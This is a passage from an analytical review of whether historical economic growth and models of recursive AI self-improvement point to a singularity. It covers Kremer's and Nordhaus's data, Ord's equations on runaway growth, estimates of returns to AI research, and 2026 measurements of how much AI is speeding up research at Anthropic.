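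A modest error in the population estimates would be enough to make the older trend disappear. Kremer's figures show population growth accelerating from about 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to about 0.061 percent a year between AD 1 and 1500. But if the population in AD 1 were 255 million instead of 170 million, growth would have slowed from about 0.042 percent a year to 0.034 percent.

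Kremer had anticipated part of this. He pointed out that random errors would count against his theory, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. He also thought that McEvedy and Jones pictured history as jumps followed by plateaus, so any bias in their guesses would work against him too. These are fair answers to the charge that bad data produced his pattern, but they don't make the data good evidence.

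Garfinkel also has doubts about the mechanism. With newer data for one of its key parameters, Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth, and it probably exaggerates how much of early growth came from inventions.

Paul Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, replied beneath Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures from AD 1 to 1500 are mostly too noisy to use, but pointed out that the slow growth they show was one of the main arguments against continuous acceleration, so discarding them weakens that side's case too. Good data begin around 1500, and he argued that growth rates rose through most of the period since then, which fits poorly with a few eras of steady growth. A theory of several eras also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better than a single curve even if it is wrong. He could see why farming might have caused a sudden change, because the food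 people grow can overtake the food they find. He thought there were too many explanations for later jumps, none of them convincing.

I doubt the existing figures can settle this question. Both sides agree that growth was extremely slow for most of the past and is now much faster, but they disagree about the shape of the curve in between, where the figures are least reliable. Garfinkel also argues mainly against a strict version of the theory, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. A weaker link would still take the curve to infinity, only more slowly, so evidence against strict proportionality is not enough to rule out a singularity.

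### Nordhaus's tests

Another approach is to ignore the distant past and look for signs of a singularity in recent statistics. The Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus did this in a paper first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He defined an economic singularity as a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply, and worked out what economists should see as it approached. The forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six of his tests.

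| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Its growth was slowing |
| Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital | Their share was rising, but would need about a century |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Apart from computers, prices were falling slowly |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
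| Information technology becomes most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need more than a century |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Their growth was slowing |

The wage test is consistent with the one about capital owners, because workers could receive a shrinking share of total income and still earn more each year if that total grew fast enough.

A seventh test concerned consumer spending. By one participant's count, the economy failed five of the seven tests, and the two it passed pointed to a singularity more than a hundred years away. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

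His tests are useful because they can change, but they are less useful as an early warning. Suppose that a fully automated sector makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year. It adds one percentage point to growth in the first year, which economists could easily mistake for a good year. Three years later it adds about eight. National statistics would show very little of the change until shortly before it became large.

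Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since turned a version of these tests into a set of indicators. Productivity is the most disputed of them, and estimates made around the start of 2026 differ even for 2025. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist*, estimates that American productivity grew by about 1.9 percent that year, slightly below the long-run average of 2 percent. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put the growth at about 2.7 percent and saw the start of a revival. Fortune (2026) quotes another economist, Stephen Brown, who noticed that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and took this as a sign that AI was contributing a lot.

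Growth in total output is a poor guide here, because building a data centre counts as output straight away, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive. According to The Nightly, Jason Furman of Harvard attributes about nine-tenths of America's growth between January and June 2025 to investment in data centres and their equipment. Even Brynjolfsson's figure would be unremarkable by the standards of the late 1990s, so by this test runaway growth had not begun.

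### When the workers are machines

In Kremer's loop, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Only the first link clearly broke, when the birth rate fell and rising wealth stopped leading to a larger population.

Growth could speed up for thousands of years and then settle down because it accelerates only when extra output produces extra researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although world output had been accelerating for ten thousand. If ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, constant growth requires ever more researchers, so a steadily growing population produces steady growth rather than acceleration.

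AI could restore that link. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting twenty years for a new generation to grow up. The AI workforce also wouldn't shrink with rising wealth the way human family sizes have. In Ord's model, the amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, so more efficient software enlarges the workforce even if nobody builds another chip.

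The repair works only if machines can do nearly all of the research and slow steps such as building chip factories don't hold them back. Human history offers no evidence on either point, because the inventors have always been people, whose numbers depended on food.

Another argument needs no theory of growth. In its summary of Davidson's report, Coefficient Giving says that growth has sped up greatly over history, for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another acceleration. This seems right, and it is enough to answer anyone who treats growth of 3 percent a year as a law of nature. Someone in AD 1000 with records of the previous thousand years would have had better grounds for believing that growth could never exceed 0.1 percent a year.

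The long record of human growth doesn't support any particular date for a singularity. Roodman's date of 2047 is based on data from a period in which more output usually meant more people, and the curve reaches infinity on time only if something else substitutes for those additional people. If AI does, the timing will depend on how fast companies can add machine researchers and how much those researchers discover, and we can't estimate either from ancient population figures. Even a good fit in the meantime would be weak evidence for the forecast, because the world's population stayed ahead of von Foerster's formula for about 25 years after the population growth rate had started to fall.

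## When would self-improvement run away, and when would it slow down?

How fast companies can add machine researchers, and how much those researchers would discover, are separate unknowns, but most recent models of self-improvement combine them in a single number. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems on some scale. In the standard model, capability grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

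The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Doubling capability doubles the rate of growth if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

| r | Type of growth | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Twice as long as the one before |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 41 percent longer than the one before |
| 1 | Exponential | The same every time |
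| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 7 percent less than the one before |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Half as long as the one before |

The equation leads to a mathematical singularity whenever the exponent r is even slightly above 1, but not once r falls to 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved it for exponents just above 1. If capability starts out growing at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.7 a year, it becomes infinite after one year when r is 2, after ten years when r is 1.1, and after a hundred years when r is 1.01.

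### Where r comes from

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord shows how to derive r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, doubling the staff makes progress only 68 percent faster, because some people do the same work or get in one another's way. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time the technology becomes twice as good, the same staff's percentage rate of improvement falls by 29 percent.

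With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does all the research, L is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so if A measures efficiency, a higher A also means a higher L. When computing power stays constant, Jones's equation becomes the standard one, with

r = 1 + λ − β

So self-improvement runs away if λ is greater than β. In the example, r is 1.25. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger workforce alone would make progress 68 percent faster, but the harder problems cancel most of that gain, leaving progress 19 percent faster than before.

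The machines in this derivation become cheaper to run but no more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since a company could also make its AI more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues, in the other direction, that adding more machines may help less than the derivation assumes. If numbers can always replace ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper considers this implausible. This objection is strongest while AI is still weaker than the best human researchers, because a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would.

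The equation also assumes that a more capable AI is better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, distinguishes an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes to it. An agent can get better at its tasks over many rounds while its improver keeps using the same strategy. If the improver adds a similar amount each round, r is 0 and growth is linear, even though the system is improving itself.

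### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Ord illustrates a runaway loop with a simplified version of a model by the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on the new computers do all the research for the next doubling. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Continued without end, the doublings would take four years in total, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

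Speed no longer becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year if no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test each new system. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but after that speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. By the end of the fourth year, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then increases 16-fold each year, making them more than 500 million times as fast after ten years. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, they would be only 32 times as fast after ten years.

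*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from slower progress. It assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the existing number of computer scientists, and that the rate of improvement rises in proportion to the size of this community as AI systems join it. The time the model takes to reach infinity depends on yearly spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, a machine equal to the whole community of computer scientists, the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting spending by 99 percent makes the wait less than five times as long, because each dollar buys more and more computing.

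He expected hardware to be cheap enough by about 2025 that spending ten million dollars a year would lead to the infinity point in 11 years. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point, and he claimed only that the scientific community's capacity might grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how strongly computing power must depend on knowledge to produce a singularity. He first assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and that every addition to knowledge multiplies their speed. This gave a singularity, but he thought it was too optimistic, since new discoveries often make older ones obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if it rises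 with the square of knowledge, there is still a singularity. That could happen if knowledge increased both the speed of each computer and the number of computers.

The same refinement applies to Solomonoff's series, in which each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last. Much smaller improvements would still lead to infinite speed in a finite time. If speed grew with the square of the generation's number, so that the tenth generation was a hundred times as fast as the first and the twentieth four hundred times, infinitely many generations would fit into about 3.3 years. But if the tenth generation were only ten times as fast as the first and the twentieth only twenty times, the total time would grow without limit as generations were added. The machines would be about 12,000 times as fast as the first generation after 20 years and would never become infinitely fast.

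### Why progress in steps makes infinity harder to reach

In 2003 Moravec also found a kind of growth between exponential and hyperbolic. If capability, A, grows at a rate close to A log A, it outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to log A. Total progress is then proportional to A log A.

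Ord checks whether such an equation has a singularity by adding up the time each small gain in capability takes, all the way to infinity. The total is finite for A<sup>2</sup>, which means there is a singularity, but infinite for A log A. In equations like these, only a narrow range of growth rates is super-exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, and a slight increase in duplicated effort or in the difficulty of finding ideas could push growth out of that range.

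The range becomes much wider when the model includes generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. The standard equation is continuous, so each tiny gain immediately contributes to the next. But a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with its successor. This kind of delay hardly matters when a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker causes feedback, because the sound gets louder in steps of only about a tenth of a second, whereas the steps in AI research can last for months.

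For example, if r is 2 and capability A starts at 1, it grows at a rate of A<sup>2</sup> a year and, in the continuous model, becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the improvement instead arrives in yearly steps, each adding A<sup>2</sup> to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This growth is extremely fast, but capability is finite at every date because only finitely many steps have happened and each has added a finite amount.

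For capability to reach infinity by some date, the self-improvement loop has to go round infinitely many times before then. Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if the times taken by the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Doing very well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by two to the power of A. But if the times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> for the nth round, capability reaches infinity after about a century, even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

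This is why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. A company that always needed three months to produce a new system could still double its systems' capability faster and faster if each system improved on the last by a larger factor. The doubling time could shrink towards zero, but capability would stay finite.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore thinks that if growth became super-exponential at all, it would normally do so without reaching a singularity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and Ord gives strong reasons to expect that this won't happen. But Chan and colleagues' definition requires only that years of progress be compressed into months, and Ord's results don't make that any less likely. Ord also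 warns that even a large constant speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

### Why measurements may not settle the question

Suppose a company's AI improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. This acceleration doesn't show that a singularity is coming, because capability would stay finite at every date even if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole course, and growth can speed up or slow down later. So measurements over a limited range can't show whether the curve will reach infinity unless researchers already know the form of the equation that governs growth.

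Even if they know it, r may be too close to 1 for them to tell whether it exceeds 1. In Moravec's equation, by the time exponential growth has multiplied capability by 148, growth with an exponent of 1.01 has multiplied it by 169. Measures of AI capability are too rough to separate those two curves reliably, although only the second has a singularity. Ord accepts that a measured exponent above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but he also recommends tracking how the exponent changes and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

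The choice of scale matters less for finding a singularity than for many other questions about AI progress. A quantity and its logarithm can grow in different ways, as the odds of winning and rating points do in chess, but if the quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

Some scales, however, can go to infinity without anything infinite happening. Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures. Counted in tasks, that average is a hundred for a system that fails at 1 percent of them and a thousand for one that fails at 0.1 percent. For a system that never fails, the average is infinite, although the success rate has only reached 100 percent. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of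 coordinates.

Ord applies this to task length as a measure of AI ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes in half its attempts. A system with an infinite time horizon could do those kinds of task perfectly at any length. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. A longer time horizon also doesn't mean a shorter generation time, because it measures the length of the tasks a system can handle, not how fast the system works.

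Efficiency has the same weakness as a measure. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited computing power, AI might remain mediocre at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists usually estimate the return on research by asking how many times a technology doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. In Jones's model this ratio is λ/β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so it has the same threshold as Ord's exponent. (Some papers call this ratio r too, although the two numbers are equal only at the threshold or when β is 1.)

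Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the speed of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers, a rough measure of research effort. In image recognition, for example, the best programs in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power required for the same results in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Across several areas, they found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies a ratio above 1. They conclude that AI could become dramatically more advanced within months of automating its own research, even without more chips.

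Estimates of how much efficiency improves with research effort span wide ranges. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort. It also cites a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which adjusts for other kinds of software progress.

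To see how much these differences matter, assume that researchers never duplicate work, computing power stays constant and the first doubling takes three months. With a ratio of 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and the continuous equation reaches infinity in a little over two years. With a ratio of 3.6, it gets there in less than eight months. With a ratio of 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress soon almost stops.

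The data behind these figures are also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the range also includes values below it, and the post calls the available measures of research effort and results very imperfect. Counting researchers ignores the growing computing power they used, which could make each researcher look more productive than they were. Measuring results only by efficiency could understate progress because it omits new abilities. Eth and Davidson say, for example, that they have no good way to measure how much of an advance it was to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

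Returns to chip research look higher than returns to software research. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought cite about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs, which agrees with the growth rates Bloom and colleagues found for chips. But better chips take longer to produce than better software, so the feedback loop through chips can be slower even if its returns are higher.

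Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combine such loops in one economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these effects outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

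The model reaches infinity in six years, but Ord's argument about generation times is a reason not to take that figure literally. The paper's more useful result is that modest automation elsewhere can help a software loop past the threshold for running away, even if the loop couldn't cross it alone. The paper also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation is one of the main things to measure.

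### Would scarce computing power block a software explosion?

In a software explosion, the number of researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't, so many of the researchers may have to wait to run experiments.

A fixed supply of computing power could reverse the result of the earlier example. There, λ was 0.75 and β was 0.5, so r was 1.25 and progress ran away. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and computing power stays fixed, the exponent on labour halves. r then falls to 0.875, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If labour and experiments can't replace each other at all, extra researchers achieve nothing once the computers are fully used.

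Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. In the example, the supply of experiments would then grow with the workforce and r would return to 1.25. They reply similarly about training time, arguing that past improvements in efficiency suggest companies could train each generation faster than the last.

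This works only if small experiments remain informative. A company can use an efficiency gain to run more experiments of the same size or to train a larger model. If it trains a larger model and has to test ideas near that model's scale, it may not be able to run any more useful experiments than before. Chan and colleagues doubt a software-only explosion because of this possibility. Nobody has shown how well small experiments would predict the behaviour of much more advanced systems, so the dispute remains open.

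More computing power would ease the shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a loop in which higher output pays for more chips and data. But an explosion that relied on this loop would not be driven by software alone, and it would have to wait for chip factories and data centres.

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, points out a further problem that more chips would not fully solve. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he objects that the standard models allow any rate of progress at any moment, given enough researchers. In his example of a robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

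AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in every training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. Researchers must also avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one AI tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

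In an afterthought to his 1985 paper, Solomonoff argued that making a machine *n* times larger would make it much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas human scientists have to communicate in words. Trammell partly agrees. He expects a large one-time gain from replacing people with machines that can share code, results and memories, but thinks the number that can usefully work together at any given time will still be limited.

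In his model, the outcome then depends on how fast that limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of machine researchers, the standard forecast holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

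In Trammell's model, an estimated returns ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one. He still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, and he proposes an experiment that would make its timing easier to forecast. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

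### What would end rapid growth

Even a loop strong enough to run away would eventually reach limits, the most distant of which are physical. Davidson and his Forethought co-authors think a millionfold improvement is possible, but that current chip technology could provide only about a hundredfold. The full millionfold would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use.

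For software, they guess that training the first AI as good as the best humans might take 100,000 times as much computing as a person's brain uses to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore make training 100,000 times more efficient. They think a further ten-millionfold improvement might be possible, though they are very unsure.

Progress could stop much sooner. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible AI of some other design. Training data contain little about things people rarely put into words, and the first self-improving system may have weaknesses that its successors inherit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not forecast every chaotic system.

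The time each generation takes also limits speed. Ord notes that AI could rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stay the same.

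Davidson and his two Forethought co-authors think the fastest conceivable progress would be about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so. Engineers can already make and test some improvements to a trained model within a day. Once these ran out, the time needed to train a new model would limit progress. Davidson and his co-authors therefore consider a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely.

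Ord combines the limits on speed and on capability into a sequence that he finds plausible:

1. Human researchers improve AI exponentially, at roughly a constant rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much faster, machine-driven rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows down.

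The percentage growth rate would thus stop rising well before growth itself ended. Someone who saw the rate level off in the third stage might think the explosion was ending, even though capability would be rising faster than ever.

The sequence could also happen more than once. In one scenario that Davidson and his Forethought co-authors find fairly plausible, a software explosion makes AI about a thousand times more efficient and then fades. Later, better chips and automated factories set off a second explosion that starts slowly but eventually becomes extremely fast. In another scenario, the software explosion multiplies efficiency by a million or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens chip-making delays so much that the next explosion begins before anyone notices a pause.

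## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to cause an explosion?

For decades people argued about self-improvement with almost no data, because no AI did enough research for anyone to measure its effect. By 2026 AI was doing enough. To judge whether an explosion is starting, researchers need to know three things:

- how much of AI research AI does
- how much faster research goes as a result
- whether each gain makes the next one come sooner

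AI could write all of a company's code and hardly speed up its research, if the researchers spent most of their time waiting for training runs. It could also double the speed of research without causing an explosion, if the speed then stayed at that level.

### How much of the work AI does

The most direct figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

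The figure for code is less informative. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time, AI that writes it instantly can at most double the researcher's output. The 26 percent covers whole pieces of research work, so it is a better guide to how much AI speeds up research. If it is a share of the time the work would have taken people, and the staff use the time they save for other research, output rises by about 35 percent. But Anthropic had to decide for itself what counted as light supervision, and two readings five months apart show little about how the figure changed between them.

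Outside tests also show AI completing longer tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half its attempts, which was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

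The doubling time is more trustworthy than the time horizons in hours. METR bases the length of a task on the average time of the people who succeeded at it, and treats that average as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

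Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the length of task that AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this effect can't explain the growth since then.

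A bigger doubt is whether test tasks resemble real research. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology forecaster who predicted the fall in solar power prices early, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside the two companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the forecast length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than the tests.

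A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stays constant, real work would lag behind the forecasts by only about 18 months at METR's pace. But Naam also found the gap widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If it keeps widening, METR's doubling time is a poor guide to when AI could take over research. Four months at one company is too short to tell whether that will happen. Ord's caution that a longer time horizon doesn't mean a shorter generation time also applies to Naam's measure.

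### Whether AI can choose what to try

Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and scored the answers by how well they matched the preferences of experienced researchers. The test contains 92 pairs, chosen because researchers held strong views about them after discussing their disagreements. Human researchers would match those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

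METR's newest tasks revealed similar weaknesses. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article notes that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

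Poor judgement may matter less when an AI can test its ideas, because it can change course after a badly chosen experiment gives a poor result. *TASTE* requires the AI to be right in advance, or at least to agree with the researchers, who may sometimes be wrong. So AI could greatly speed up work on known problems while people still choose the problems.

### How much faster research goes

Staff surveys are a poor way to measure a speed-up. Anthropic relied partly on one for its February 2026 risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

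METR then got a much closer look, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale.

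| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress since October 2025, relative to the previous 19 months |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

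METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and no change in the underlying pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to believe.

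Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are a reason to give METR's judgement less weight than a published study, but not to ignore it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its estimate was higher than Anthropic's public one.

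In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version also gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

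### Computing power and AI's own contribution

A company can also progress faster by spending more on computing power. If Anthropic had trained its models with much more of it, their scores would have risen even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

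On these figures, AI has raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to about 1.9 times. With the estimate for all developers, the rise would be from about 1.1 to 1.4 times. Either would be a large effect for a technology that, as recently as March, did about 1 percent of Anthropic's research without close supervision. Most of the gain must have come from AI helping people with work they still directed.

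But the two causes are not fully separate. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company that wants more of these systems has to buy or rent more computing power. Part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI may therefore depend on rising spending, and would fade if spending stopped growing. A software explosion requires progress to keep accelerating while computing power stays the same. No leading company has tried to do research under that constraint, and METR's estimate does not show whether progress would keep accelerating.

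### Whether each gain makes the next one come sooner

The strongest case for alarm is a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Its authors, who all wrote in a personal capacity, include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that an automated workforce equal to millions of researchers would help build better versions of itself. They urge governments to prepare beforehand, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

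The calculation behind this uses the return on research effort, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Dong (2026) gives the paper's numbers in a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The central estimates, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, are about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

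The two ends of that range imply very different rates of acceleration. If researchers never duplicate work and computing power stays constant, a return of 1.9 makes research ten times faster after software efficiency has doubled about seven times, an improvement of about 130 times. With a return of 1.2, it takes about twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement. The estimates come from periods when people did the research, so they can't show whether returns would stay the same as machines took over and the easier improvements ran out.

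Tom Davidson, who had helped to estimate these returns before, used METR's assessment to examine the loop in more detail. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three links:

1. More capable AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

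Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability has recently led to a big increase in labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the second. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running out of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. Some algorithms might also work only at a larger scale, in which case researchers could not discover them without bigger training runs.

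He sees modest evidence that the third link is stronger than he thought, since some recent progress came easily, for example through reinforcement learning. Sceptics who doubt that AI caused the speed-up need another explanation, and if it is that improvements have become easier to find, that would also strengthen the loop. But reinforcement learning could be a one-time gain from companies adopting a powerful method and scaling it up quickly.

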